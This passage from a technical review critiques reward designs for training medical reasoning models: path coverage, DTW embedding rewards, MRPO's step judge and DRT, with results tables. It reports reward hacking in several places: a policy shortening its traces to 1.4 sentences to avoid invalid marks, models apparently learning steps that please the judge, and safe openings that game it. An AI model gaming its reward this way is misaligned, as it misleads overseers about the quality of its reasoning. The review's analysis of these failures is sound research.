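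Kansal and Jha used graph paths to score the reasoning trace itself. In addition to the word-overlap reward that lowered accuracy in their experiments, they tried a reward for mentioning the concepts on a path. They had generated each exam question from such a path, so they knew which concepts a full explanation should include. Coverage is the share of the tokens in those concepts' names that occur in the trace:

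path reward = min(1.2 × coverage + 0.3 if at least two tokens match, 1.5)

They then multiplied this by a penalty for repetition. In the final version, a right answer added 0.1 and a wrong answer subtracted 1. A trace that mentions every concept but reaches the wrong answer can therefore score 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, while a trace that reaches the right answer in different terms, with no matches, scores 0.1. If these were the two rollouts in a group, GRPO would reinforce the one with the wrong answer.

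The reward comes from a graph, but the formula does not include the graph's relations. One of the paper's example paths links pregnancy to the drug oxandrolone through the relation "may contraindicate". A trace with the claim that oxandrolone is safe in pregnancy would match the same tokens as one with a warning against it.

When Kansal and Jha trained Qwen3-8B without supervised fine-tuning first, adding path coverage to the correctness reward lowered accuracy at all three training set sizes, by 1.8 to 3.3 points. Fine-tuning the model first gave very different results:

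| Reward after supervised fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 70.86% |
| Correctness | 79.46% |
| Correctness, with a larger penalty for errors | 79.54% |
| Path coverage | 79.29% |
| Path coverage and correctness | 68.03% |
| Path coverage and correctness, with a larger penalty for errors | 82.20% |

The best combination beat correctness with the same penalty by 2.7 points, or about 98 of the 3,675 test questions, which is more than chance in the choice of questions would normally produce. But path coverage and ordinary correctness each reached about 79%, while their combination reached only 68%, so the results seem very sensitive to the details of training. The test questions also came from the same graph as the rewards, which favors a model that has learned to follow the graph's paths.

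Accuracy does not show whether the traces became more reliable. Kansal and Jha present, as a good example, a trace about a 17-year-old girl with bone cancer. The model correctly identifies the risk of birth defects from anabolic steroids as the main concern, but it also describes the patient as "not yet of childbearing age". Path coverage cannot penalize this false statement, and accuracy does not reflect it because the final answer is right.

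*Lung-R1* (2026) describes a model for diagnosing lung disease, trained with a reward that comes closer to checking what the trace asserts. Half of the reward depends on the diagnosis. A quarter depends on how well facts from a lung-disease graph support the medical claims in the trace, with each claim counting as fully, partly or not supported. The last quarter depends on whether the relations in the trace agree with the graph, including their direction. A trace that confused a cause with its effect should therefore score lower, even if it named the right concepts.

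If each part runs from 0 to 1, a wrong diagnosis with perfect support from the graph gets 0.5, the same as a right diagnosis with no support. A true claim missing from the graph evidence counts as unsupported, so a policy could raise its reward by leaving out an unusual but important fact about the patient.

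## Comparing steps by meaning in medical image questions

Overlap rewards give credit only for exact matches of words, concept identifiers or links in a graph. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (Gulluk and Gevaert, 2026) tested a reward based on similarity of meaning in medical visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers a question about an image such as an X-ray or a microscope slide. Each sentence of the model's reasoning trace was turned into a list of numbers, which was used to measure its distance from the sentences of a reference trace. Adding a reward based on this distance to one for correct answers raised average accuracy by three percentage points. But some opposite statements are closer together by this measure than some synonyms, and the experiment does not show whether the model's reasoning became sounder.

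### Sentence embeddings

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a sentence. The network that produces it, called an encoder, is trained on pairs of related sentences to give both sentences similar numbers. Gulluk and Gevaert used all-mpnet-base-v2, a popular general-purpose encoder that turns any sentence into 768 numbers. These numbers act as the coordinates of a point, so sentences with similar meanings should lie close together.

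Researchers usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, as *MRG-R1* did with its lists of X-ray findings. Gulluk and Gevaert used the straight-line distance between the points instead. This encoder gives every embedding a length of 1, so either measure can be worked out from the other:

distance = √(2 − 2 × cosine)

A cosine of 1 corresponds to a distance of 0, a cosine of 0.5 to a distance of 1, and a cosine of 0 to a distance of 1.41.

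### Dynamic time warping

A trace becomes a sequence of points, one for each reasoning step, with the final answer as the last point. Two traces rarely have the same number of steps, so matching them by position would soon pair steps that don't correspond. Dynamic time warping (DTW) lines up two sequences that move at different speeds, such as two recordings of the same tune, by finding the alignment with the smallest total distance between matched points.

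The method starts with a grid. Each row is a step in the policy's trace, each column is a step in the reference, and each cell holds the distance between the two. Here is an invented example with three steps on each side:

| | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Reference 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | **0.2** | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Policy 2 | 1.0 | **0.4** | 0.8 |
| Policy 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | **0.6** |

A path runs from the top left cell to the bottom right one. Each move goes down (the next policy step, with the same reference step), right (the next reference step, with the same policy step), or diagonally (the next step in both). The DTW distance is the smallest sum of cell values along any path. In this grid, the diagonal path has the smallest sum, 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2.

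A program can fill in the grid from the top left instead of trying every path. It adds to each cell the lowest total among the neighbors above, to the left and to the upper left. The total in the last cell is the answer.

Gulluk and Gevaert divide this distance by the number of reference steps and convert it to a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = exp(−DTW distance / number of reference steps)

The example gives exp(−1.2 / 3) = exp(−0.4), or about 0.67. A perfect copy of the reference gets 1.

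Extra steps lower the reward. Suppose the policy adds a useful check between its second and third steps, and the nearest reference step that the path can pair it with is 0.8 away. The path must now visit a fourth cell, which raises its total distance to 2.0. The reference still has three steps, so the reward falls to exp(−2.0 / 3), or 0.51. An extra step leaves the reward unchanged only if it is identical to the reference step beside it, so an original check is penalized even though repeating a reference sentence word for word is not. Leaving out a step usually lowers the reward too, because one of the remaining steps then has to be paired with two reference steps.

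Order also matters because the path can never move backwards. A policy that describes the heart before the lungs will lose reward if the reference describes the lungs first, even if both descriptions are accurate.

### Who wrote the reference traces

Most medical VQA datasets contain only questions, images and short answers, so Gulluk and Gevaert had to generate the reasoning. They used a search method from *Mulberry* (2024), in which several models build on each other's partial solutions. Two models that can see images, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2-VL-7B, proposed the next steps, and the search dropped any step that DeepSeek-R1 rejected. The search continued until a trace reached the known answer or it hit the limit on attempts.

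DeepSeek-R1 takes only text as input, so it cannot use the X-ray to check whether the heart is enlarged, though it can detect a step that is medically implausible or contradicts an earlier one. The traces are therefore more likely to be consistent with the answer than accurate about the rest of the image.

Some of the published examples show how loose this check was. One question asks what a chest CT scan shows, and the correct option is herniation of the right *upper* lobe of the lung. The reference trace describes the *lower* part of the right lung as displaced downwards, then chooses the correct option because the alternatives, such as appendicitis, fit even less well. In another trace, nine steps lead to the conclusion that a patient's heart is enlarged. Two of them explain that the heart should take up less than half the width of the chest, but no step compares the two. A policy that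 copied either trace would get the full DTW reward.

Much of the text is also routine. The heart trace identifies the image as a grayscale chest X-ray, lists the organs shown and restates the question. These sentences count as much as the one describing the heart.

### Results on six benchmarks

Gulluk and Gevaert first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads text and images, on the generated traces. They then trained it using GRPO with different combinations of rewards. The format reward was 1 if the output had the required tags, and the exact-match reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer. The full version summed these two rewards and the DTW reward with equal weight. The table shows the accuracy of the final answers.

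| Benchmark | Fine-tuning only | Format | Format and exact match | Format, exact match and DTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA | 0.514 | 0.643 | 0.664 | 0.710 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.613 | 0.641 |
| VQA-RAD | 0.578 | 0.546 | 0.665 | 0.676 |
| SLAKE | 0.761 | 0.716 | 0.771 | 0.817 |
| VQA-Med | 0.681 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.733 |
| OmniMedVQA | 0.510 | 0.410 | 0.522 | 0.557 |
| Mean | 0.598 | 0.594 | 0.659 | 0.689 |

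Exact match added 6.5 points to the mean, and DTW added another 3.0. The DTW version did best on all six benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence that the reward helps than six independent results would be. All six scores seem to come from the same training procedure, so a lucky run could have raised several at once.

A gain of one to five points from DTW is hard to interpret without repeated training runs, because larger changes appear in the format column, where the reward depends only on the tags. Average accuracy barely changed with that reward, but accuracy rose by 13 points on PathVQA and fell by 10 on OmniMedVQA. Some of the rise might come from answers that the scoring program could not find before, but that would not explain the fall. The paper gives margins of about 0.01 for the scores but does not say whether they come from repeated runs.

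Part of the improvement may also come from the answer rather than the reasoning. The final answer is the last point in each sequence, and the path always pairs the two last points, so the DTW reward gives partial credit for an answer close to the reference. For example, one question asks about bright spots at the edge of the aorta, the body's main artery. The benchmark's answer is "calcified atherosclerosis", while the generated trace concludes that they are probably calcifications or atherosclerotic plaques. Exact match gives no credit for such an answer, but its embedding may be close enough to the reference to earn some. Running DTW on the reasoning steps alone would have shown how much this partial credit matters.

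The paper's other measures, which include BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, add little independent evidence. They all compare final answers with reference answers. Average ROUGE-L rose from 0.719 to 0.748 when DTW was added, and BERTScore rose from 0.870 to 0.881. But many answers are a single word, and for those, word overlap is nearly the same as accuracy. On PathVQA, for example, the full version scored 0.710 for accuracy and 0.713 for single-word BLEU.

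The gain was similar on what the paper calls open questions, where average accuracy rose from 49.2% to 52.5%. After the full training, the model still answered only 13.6% of the open questions on PathVQA correctly. On OmniMedVQA's open questions, fine-tuning alone did slightly better than any version with GRPO.

The tables include no scores for the reasoning traces. Gulluk and Gevaert did not ask doctors to read the traces or count false statements about the images, so the results support a claim only about the answers.

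### The missing controls

The DTW reward could have raised accuracy without teaching the model anything about medical reasoning. Like other trace rewards, it lets GRPO learn from groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. It may also have kept the model close to the style and length of the traces it was fine-tuned on, which might prevent a decline like the one the format reward produced on OmniMedVQA.

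A run with reference traces from other questions would help separate these explanations. If accuracy rose just as much, the content of the references could not be the reason. Shuffling the steps within each reference would test whether their order matters, which is the main assumption behind DTW. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports such a run. The random reward in the BLEUBERI experiment served a similar purpose.

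The study also has no run that scores the reasoning with BLEU or ROUGE-L, so it can't show whether comparing meanings works better than counting matching words. Adding that comparison would take little work, since the references already exist.

Gulluk and Gevaert tried only one alternative for scoring the trace, Needleman-Wunsch alignment, which biologists use to compare DNA or protein sequences. It pairs each step with at most one other step, and an unpaired step is called a gap. The score adds up the cosine similarities of the pairs, then subtracts one penalty for each pair whose similarity is below a threshold and another for each gap. The penalty is larger for the first gap in a row than for those that follow.

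DTW penalizes a surplus step more the less it resembles the reference, whereas Needleman-Wunsch alignment can treat it as a gap with a fixed penalty. Depending on the penalty values, Needleman-Wunsch could therefore penalize a long and unusual but correct check less than DTW would.

Average accuracy was 0.672 with Needleman-Wunsch alignment, 0.689 with DTW and 0.676 with both. DTW's advantage came largely from SLAKE, where it scored 0.817. Needleman-Wunsch scored 0.767 there, slightly below exact match without any trace reward. On VQA-Med, Needleman-Wunsch did better than DTW, at 0.740 against 0.733. The paper doesn't give the penalties or how the alignment score was scaled in the total reward. If the raw score was used, ten well-matched steps could have earned several times as much reward as a right answer, so a poor choice of scale might explain the difference.

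### Opposite statements with similar embeddings

Both methods depend on the encoder to put correct paraphrases closer to the reference than false statements. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, tested the same encoder on pairs of medical phrases. The distances in this table follow from their cosines:

| Pair | Meaning | Cosine | Distance |
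|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of tumour / No evidence of tumour | Opposite | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Leukaemia / Leukemia | Same | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Heart attack / Myocardial infarction | Same | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| History of diabetes / No history of diabetes | Opposite | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| CHF / Congestive heart failure | Same | 0.27 | 1.21 |

The encoder puts the two opposite statements about a tumor closer together than the British and American spellings of leukemia. It does separate the two statements about diabetes, but less than it separates "heart failure" from its abbreviation.

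Such an error barely lowers the reward in a ten-step trace. Suppose a policy copies nine reference steps exactly and changes "no evidence of tumour" to "evidence of tumour" in the tenth. The total distance is 0.51, or 0.051 per step, so the reward is exp(−0.051), or 0.95. Another policy gets every step right but rewords each one about as much as "metastatic lesion in liver" rewords "liver metastases", which has a cosine of 0.88. Its reward is only 0.61. Full sentences may behave differently from short phrases, but here the wrong trace scores higher than the correct one, as it did with word overlap in the clot example. In both cases, a reward for the final answer helps only if the error changes that answer.

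The same weakness appeared in tests on full sentences. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) gave encoders a sentence, a close paraphrase and a negated version. All-mpnet-base-v2 placed the paraphrase closer to the original than the negated version 71.45% of the time (chance is 50%). On a harder test that combined negation with opposites, it picked the right paraphrase from three options only 31.32% of the time, slightly below chance. The best of the newer, larger encoders reached 81.78%, so Gulluk and Gevaert could probably have improved their reward by changing the encoder.

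In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to encoders learning what words mean from the surrounding text, since a statement and its denial appear in very similar contexts. With all-mpnet-base-v2, "Global warming is real" had a higher cosine similarity to "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than to a sentence saying there was no doubt that it is real (0.78).

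Truong and colleagues retrained the encoder on sentences paired with negated and cautiously worded versions. The first cosine fell to 0.39, and the second rose to 0.85. On a search test where two queries differ by a negation, the share of cases with both results in the right order rose from 8.1% to 40.6%, where guessing would get 25%. Average performance on general tasks fell only from 58.8 to 57.1, although ordinary search suffered more. Such an encoder could replace the original in the DTW reward with no other change. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) released a negation-aware version of the same model.

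Medical training alone does not seem to solve the problem. Spaanderman and colleagues also tested a medical encoder, which raised the cosine similarity between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" to 0.88, but also raised it between the two opposite statements about a tumor to 0.96. They chose the medical encoder for their study and recommended handling negation with separate rules.

### Left, right and the names of drugs

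A scan report that puts a tumor in the wrong lung can be as dangerous as one that misses it. Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *QureRadEmbed*, found that a general encoder with four billion parameters told left from right with an accuracy of 0.661. After they trained it on more than a million radiology reports and on descriptions that differed only in details such as side or size, its accuracy rose above 0.98 on short synthetic descriptions.

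Whole reports were still a problem. Prabhu and colleagues made two versions of a report. In one, they moved a finding to the wrong side of the body by changing a single sentence. In the other, they reworded every sentence but kept the meaning. The version with the error should have scored lower, but it did so in only 9.7% of comparisons for X-rays and 7.4% for CT scans, because rewording the whole report changed the embedding more than switching the side did.

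Comparing sentence by sentence raised these figures to 45.2% and 63.0%, which supports the decision to embed each reasoning step separately. *Med-R³* (2025), which trains a model to search for medical information and reason about it, instead compares the whole reasoning text with each reference using a single cosine. Its other rewards, including one for the medical entities in the text, may catch some of what the cosine misses. DTW keeps the steps separate but then adds up their distances, so small differences in wording across many steps can still outweigh one wrong side.

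None of these embedding tests replaced one drug with another. If Truong and colleagues' explanation is right, heparin and warfarin should have similar embeddings, since both appear in sentences about clots, doses and bleeding. The drop in DTW reward from swapping them is unknown but would be easy to measure.

The nearest evidence comes from *MedFabric* (2026), which tests programs that look for false statements in medical text. Small changes in wording are hard to detect even when a program can compare each statement with a source passage. One such program caught about two thirds of the cases in which a medical term had been replaced by another, and 58.8% of those in which one word reversed the meaning.

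Language models that read both texts are better at detecting when left and right are swapped. In the comparison by Prabhu and colleagues, GREEN, which uses a language model to find and explain errors in radiology reports, scored the wrong-sided report lower in 80.6% of cases for X-rays and 77.8% for CT scans. It took 2,755 seconds per thousand pairs of reports, while whole-report embeddings took 8.8 seconds. Training would require this slower scoring for every rollout.

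## Judging each step against an expert rationale

*Breaking Failure Cascades* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces Medical Reasoning-aware Policy Optimization (MRPO), which uses OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to judge every sentence of every reasoning trace against a reference rationale. Training one model on 13,381 questions about medical images, with eight rollouts per question, took about 107,000 calls to GPT-5-mini and cost $215.

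MRPO penalizes invalid steps only in rollouts whose answer it counts as wrong, and it penalizes earlier ones more heavily. It judges answers with a text-similarity score, so an answer that names the wrong lung can still count as correct.

### Early errors and wrong answers

Before training anything, Jung and colleagues had four existing models answer open-ended questions from three collections of medical images. GPT-5-mini marked each sentence of the models' reasoning as valid or invalid, and the researchers recorded where the first invalid one appeared. The earlier it appeared, the more often the final answer was wrong. Among the wrong answers, an earlier first error was also followed by a larger share of invalid sentences.

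In one of the paper's examples, a model given a photograph of a liver describes its surface as spongy, like lung tissue. It then mistakes the pale nodules for air spaces and a cavity for an airway, and answers "lung".

Jung and colleagues conclude that early errors trigger later ones. This is plausible, but a difficult image could cause both. The marking also creates part of the pattern, because GPT-5-mini has the correct answer and marks a late step valid mainly if it leads toward that answer, so a trace heading for a wrong answer will almost inevitably get invalid marks near its end. Correcting the first error and letting the model continue would better test whether early errors cause later ones.

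### What makes a step valid

GPT-5-mini receives the image, the question, the correct answer, the reference rationale and the model's reasoning trace. It checks whether each sentence of the trace agrees with the rationale and whether that sentence contributes directly to the correct answer. A sentence that meets either criterion counts as valid, since doctors can reach the same diagnosis by different routes. Sentences that only announce a plan or repeat an earlier step meet neither criterion.

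The instructions require a sentence to match the rationale on details that word overlap and embeddings tend to miss. A sentence disagrees with the rationale if it puts a finding on the wrong side of the body, or if it mentions "tissue changes" where the rationale names a specific disease. But a sentence needs to pass only one of the two tests. If the correct answer is "pneumonia" and the rationale places it in the right lung, the sentence "The left lung shows pneumonia" fails the first test but can pass the second because it names the answer.

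The rationales come from *MedThink* (Gai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, drafted them from the image, the question and the correct answer. Physicians then checked each draft for coherence, relevance and accuracy, and wrote a rationale themselves only if GPT-4V had failed three times.

Since GPT-4V already had the answer, a rationale may justify the answer without showing how to find it. One rationale explains that a spleen looks oval because of the angle at which the scan cuts through it, which would not help anyone recognize the oval shape in the first place. The results in Gai and colleagues fit this concern. A small model trained without rationales reached 79.0% accuracy on yes-or-no and similar questions from one collection. Accuracy rose to 83.5% when the model was trained to write the rationale after the answer, but fell to 73.9% when it was trained to write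 the rationale first.

There is better evidence that giving a judge any reference at all helps. For *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) had medical experts write step-by-step rationales for 500 difficult questions. They then compared automatic scores with experts' scores of the reasoning of twelve language models. Scores from a judge that had the expert rationales correlated with the experts' scores at 0.68 to 0.87. The correlations for a judge without the rationales never exceeded 0.27, and those for BLEU, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and two similar measures ranged from −0.17 to 0.45. However, the experts scored the models' reasoning by checking which of the reference steps it contained. The judge with the rationales had the same task, so some of its advantage came from using the experts' scoring method.

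### The reshaped advantage

MRPO starts from a total reward for each rollout:

R = answer score + share of valid steps + length term

The answer score and the share of valid steps both range from 0 to 1. The length term is 0 for traces of four to ten sentences and negative for shorter or longer ones. GRPO converts each rollout's total into an advantage A in the usual way.

If the answer counts as right, every token keeps that advantage. If it counts as wrong, MRPO gives each step its own advantage. For step k of K, this is:

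- −exp(1 − (k − 1)/(K − 1)) × |A| if the step is invalid
- +|A| if the step is valid

In a trace with five steps, the multipliers are:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If invalid | −2.72 | −2.12 | −1.65 | −1.28 | −1 |
| If valid | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

MRPO therefore rewards valid steps even in failed rollouts, which can be useful. In a case from Zhou and colleagues, a man who has been in the hospital for a week after a stroke develops a fever and a cough. The model correctly infers a bacterial infection and then pneumonia caught in the hospital, but names the wrong bacterium. If this rollout had a negative advantage, ordinary GRPO would discourage the two correct inferences along with the mistake, while MRPO would reinforce them and discourage only the mistake.

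However, taking the absolute value of A has the odd effect that MRPO reinforces a failed rollout's valid steps more strongly the further the rollout falls below its group's mean. For example, if a failed rollout has an advantage of −2 and its only valid sentence is "This is a chest X-ray," that sentence gets +2. The same sentence gets only +0.5 in a successful rollout with an advantage of +0.5.

### Left lower lobe, right lower lobe

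GPT-5-mini judges the steps, but it does not decide which answers count as wrong during training. That depends on the answer score:

answer score = 0.25 × (ROUGE-1 + BLEU-1) + 0.5 × BERTScore

ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1 count shared single words. BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text, using embeddings that depend on context. An answer counts as right if its score is above 0.6.

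Suppose the correct answer is "right lower lobe" and the model answers "left lower lobe". Two of the three words match, so ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1 are both 2/3 and together contribute 0.33. The answer then passes if BERTScore is above about 0.53, which the two shared words would almost guarantee. Even if each of them matched at 0.9 and "left" had no similarity to "right", BERTScore would be 0.6.

In practice, embeddings of "left" and "right" are likely to be similar, which would raise BERTScore further. Studies of whole reports found the same weakness. *Image-aware Evaluation of Generated Medical Reports* (Dawidowicz, Hirsch and Tal, 2024) shows that common measures give very high scores to X-ray reports that differ by one word about location. *Beyond Fluency* (Palau, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard measures often fail to penalize MRI reports that place a finding at the wrong level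 of the spine. *ReEvalMed* (2025) found that BERTScore tolerates rewording but does not penalize clinically significant errors enough.

Correct answers can also score too low to pass. If an answer shares no words with the reference, ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1 are 0 and the total cannot exceed 0.5. "Myocardial infarction" therefore counts as wrong when the reference is "heart attack", however similar their embeddings are.

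Long answers have a similar problem. One question asks how a type of brain tumor looks under the microscope, and the reference answer is just "small". A model answered "dense population of small, round cells with uniform nuclei and scant cytoplasm", which Jung and colleagues treat as correct. The usual F1 version of ROUGE-1 would give this answer at most 0.56, so the answer would have counted as wrong in training.

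Marking a wrong answer correct probably does more harm than marking a right answer wrong, because the right answer's valid steps still get a positive advantage. If the wrong answer "left lower lobe" is marked correct, MRPO applies none of its penalties. GPT-5-mini may well mark the sentence with the wrong side as invalid, but in a five-step trace this lowers the total reward by only 0.2. The rollout could still score above its group's mean, and training would then reinforce the error.

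Jung and colleagues chose 0.6 because it lies halfway between the average score of answers GPT-5-mini had labeled right and the average score of those it had labeled wrong. That midpoint does not show how much the two groups' scores overlap. They already ran GPT-5-mini on every rollout, so a simple alternative would have been to use it to label the answer as well.

### Results on four models

Jung and colleagues trained four base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on 11,136 questions from eight collections, three of which had also supplied the training questions. GPT-5-mini graded the answers. The table shows average accuracy in percent. GDPO is the variant of GRPO that normalizes each reward separately.

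| Base model | Before | Supervised | GRPO | GDPO | MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 23.36 | 23.59 | 26.06 | 25.92 | 26.79 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 26.83 | 26.79 | 28.69 | 29.01 | 29.09 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 27.64 | 27.19 | 29.74 | 29.23 | 30.48 |
| InternVL3-8B-Instruct | 28.07 | 27.94 | 30.84 | 30.11 | 31.94 |

MRPO had the best average on all four models, beating GRPO by 0.40 to 1.10 points and GDPO by 0.08 to 1.83. A gap of 0.08 points is about nine questions. The researchers trained each version only once, so the smaller gaps could easily come from chance differences between runs.

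The comparison of judges in the paper's appendix shows that the GRPO runs also used GPT-5-mini's step reward. The table therefore shows what the reshaped advantage added, which was about one point or less, but not what judging the steps added, because no run used the answer score alone. Most of the improvement over the base models came with ordinary GRPO, and the step reward may account for much or very little of it.

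The same applies to the paper's most striking result. The share of first errors in the first 40% of the trace fell from 58.6% before training to 13.4% with MRPO, but it had already fallen to 21.6% with GRPO. These percentages include only traces with at least one invalid step, so they measure how early errors began, not how many traces had errors.

A model can also avoid early errors by starting with a safe statement, since the judge is told to accept a first or second sentence that correctly names the type of image. The MRPO model opens this way in all three published comparisons, for example by stating that the image is an axial CT slice. Naming the scan correctly is useful but much easier than finding the disease.

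MRPO seemed to help models recover from early errors. When the first error came in the first fifth of the trace, 43.4% of the later steps were also invalid with MRPO, compared with 58.3% for GRPO and 65.0% before training. In one example, the model first interprets dark areas on an MRI scan as fluid, which suggests the wrong type of scan. It then notices that the fat under the skin is bright and corrects itself.

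### Is the early penalty responsible?

Jung and colleagues tried other ways of penalizing invalid steps on two of the models. The first row of this table is ordinary GRPO.

| Penalty for invalid steps | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.06 | 28.69 |
| Fixed amount | 24.68 | 27.05 |
| Multiplier of 1 at every step | 24.16 | 25.19 |
| Multiplier falling evenly from 1 to 0 | 25.18 | 27.70 |
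| Multiplier falling from 1 to 0, faster at first | 25.05 | 27.35 |
| MRPO, falling from 2.72 to 1 | 26.79 | 29.09 |

They conclude that penalizing early errors more heavily helps, since the last three rows beat the two flat penalties. But two of those three did worse than GRPO with no special penalty. MRPO's multipliers are also larger overall, averaging 1.75 over five steps. A run with a flat multiplier of 1.75 would show whether the penalty's timing or its size made the difference.

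The fixed penalty also led to reward hacking. The policy cut its traces to an average of 1.4 sentences because shorter traces contain fewer sentences that the judge can mark as invalid.

When the researchers applied the special advantages to every rollout instead of only those with wrong answers, accuracy fell to 25.55% and 27.34%, below ordinary GRPO on both models. However, restricting them to wrong answers means that an invalid step that leads to a right answer escapes the extra penalty. Ding and colleagues, by contrast, got better results in mathematics by treating right answers with flawed reasoning as wrong.

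The choice of judge made a larger difference than the reshaping. When the judge was Med-PRM, a trained step checker that cannot see the image, training with MRPO lowered both models' accuracy, to 23.16% and 24.34%. When the judge was one of two open models that can see images, accuracy after training was between 25.49% and 28.26%.

### Was the judge grading its own work?

GPT-5-mini supplied the step reward, graded the final answers and located the first errors, so a policy could have improved partly by learning to produce what GPT-5-mini scores highly. To address this, Jung and colleagues had two other models repeat the grading. They report that MRPO remained more accurate than GRPO on all four base models, with a lead of 0.30 to 1.24 points on the three Qwen models.

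When the open model Qwen3-VL-30B gave the step reward and GPT-5-mini only graded the answers, MRPO still beat GRPO by 0.76 and 0.25 points. The accuracy gains are small, but they do not seem to depend on using the same model for both tasks.

The improvement in reasoning depends more on who measures it. This table shows the percentage of first errors that came early, according to each judge:

| Judge | Before | GRPO | MRPO |
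|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 58.6 | 21.6 | 13.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.8 | 23.3 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.3 | 24.1 | 19.4 |

MRPO's lead over GRPO shrinks from 8.2 points with GPT-5-mini as the judge to 6.6 with Claude and 4.7 with GPT-5.4, so some of the lead was probably specific to GPT-5-mini. All three judges used the same criteria and rationales, so changing the judge will not reveal whether the criteria make safe openings look like good reasoning.

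Comparing the models question by question raises a similar doubt. On the three familiar collections, only the MRPO model was right on 1,167 questions, and only the GRPO model on 1,024. Among the traces that reached a wrong answer when the other model was right, GPT-5-mini found no invalid step in 48% of the MRPO traces and 32% of the GRPO traces. MRPO may have taught the models to write steps that satisfy the judge without leading to the right answer. A less worrying explanation is that more of its errors came in the wording of the answer. For example, one trace describes a spleen with a smooth, curved outline and then calls it "lobulated".

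Human checks were limited. One medical student graded 600 answers and 355 reasoning steps, agreeing with GPT-5-mini on 86.4% of the answers and 84.8% of the steps. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.71 for both. This agreement is respectable, but if disagreements were spread evenly across steps, more than half of all five-step traces would contain at least one disputed step.

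The student also saw only traces from a model that had not yet trained on the judge's marks. Agreement could be lower after that training, which gives the policy thousands of chances to find sentences that the judge wrongly accepts. The most useful next test would be to have doctors mark a sample of MRPO traces without knowing which method produced them.

Other studies suggest that judges vary a lot in reliability. Across 13 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), the correlation between judges and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94. In *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), most language models caught at least 94% of the clinically significant errors in radiology reports but also tended to flag harmless differences as serious. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on both counts. A judge with this bias would reject sound steps that differ from the rationale, and MRPO could then penalize those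 steps at up to 2.72 times the normal strength.

### Counting the reference steps instead

MRPO's judge checks each of the model's sentences against the reference, so a trace can leave out a crucial step and still have only valid sentences. *DRT* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead counts how many reference steps the model has reproduced. Its method, Dense Reasoning Trace, trains a model to reason in short phrases joined by arrows, mostly on mathematics problems with and without images. GPT-5.1 wrote the reference traces and then checked them for invented observations and unsupported conclusions.

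The judge, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, counts a reference step as matched if the trace reaches the same intermediate result, even in different words. It then counts how many of those matches rely on invented information, such as a length that the diagram does not give. If a student correctly guesses that an angle is 60°, the judge counts the step as matched but also records that the match has no basis. MRPO's marks have no separate category for such matches.

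The main part of the reward is 0.9 for a right answer and 0.8 times the share of reference steps matched for a wrong one. The reward then falls by up to half, in proportion to the share of matches with invented support. A bonus of up to 0.3 depends on the share of steps matched and the number of useful steps in the trace. A smaller bonus is given for extra checks on long problems.

Suppose the reference rationale has five steps. A right answer whose only matched step rests on an invented value gets 0.45 from the main reward and almost nothing from the bonus. A wrong answer with four soundly matched steps gets 0.64 plus a bonus of 0.19, for a total of 0.83. The reward thus favors a wrong answer with mostly sound reasoning over a right answer based on an invented value, which an outcome reward cannot do.

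But it can also favor a wrong answer over a correct solution by another method. A trace that soundly matches nine of ten reference steps but gets the answer wrong scores 0.72 plus 0.24, or 0.96. A correct answer reached by a completely different method matches no steps and scores 0.90, because both bonuses are multiplied by the share of steps matched. Judging steps by meaning allows for different wording but not for different methods. MRPO's second test, whether a step contributes to the answer, is more lenient toward other methods.

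The penalty for invention also covers only matched steps, so a false statement that corresponds to nothing in the reference draws no direct penalty. In medicine, that could be a made-up allergy or an extra finding on a scan. The judge's prompt does not include the image, so the judge can recognize an invented observation only from the text.

Xu and colleagues ran the comparison missing from the MRPO study. With rewards for only format and the answer, average accuracy over five tests was 64.5%. Adding credit for matched steps and the penalty for invention raised it to 66.1%, and adding the bonuses raised it to 67.2%. A model that reasoned in ordinary prose scored only 0.6 points higher with the full reward than with an answer-only reward. Short steps that each state one result are probably easier to match with a reference, so the gain may not carry over to medical explanations.

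They also measured how far the policy had adapted to its judge. The Qwen judge's average reward rose by 0.318 during training. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the same rollouts with the same criteria, the rise was 0.267 and 0.273, or about 15% less. Repeating the training with either of these models as the judge gave nearly the same final accuracy, 67.5% and 66.9%. A Qwen judge with 8 billion parameters gave 63.5%, which was worse than not scoring the steps.

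## Clinical reasoning scored by format, written criteria and evidence

MRPO and DRT both need a reference trace for every training question, but other medical rewards do not. The simplest score only the layout of the output, while others have a judge model apply written criteria or compare the reasoning with medical documents.

### Tags and step markers

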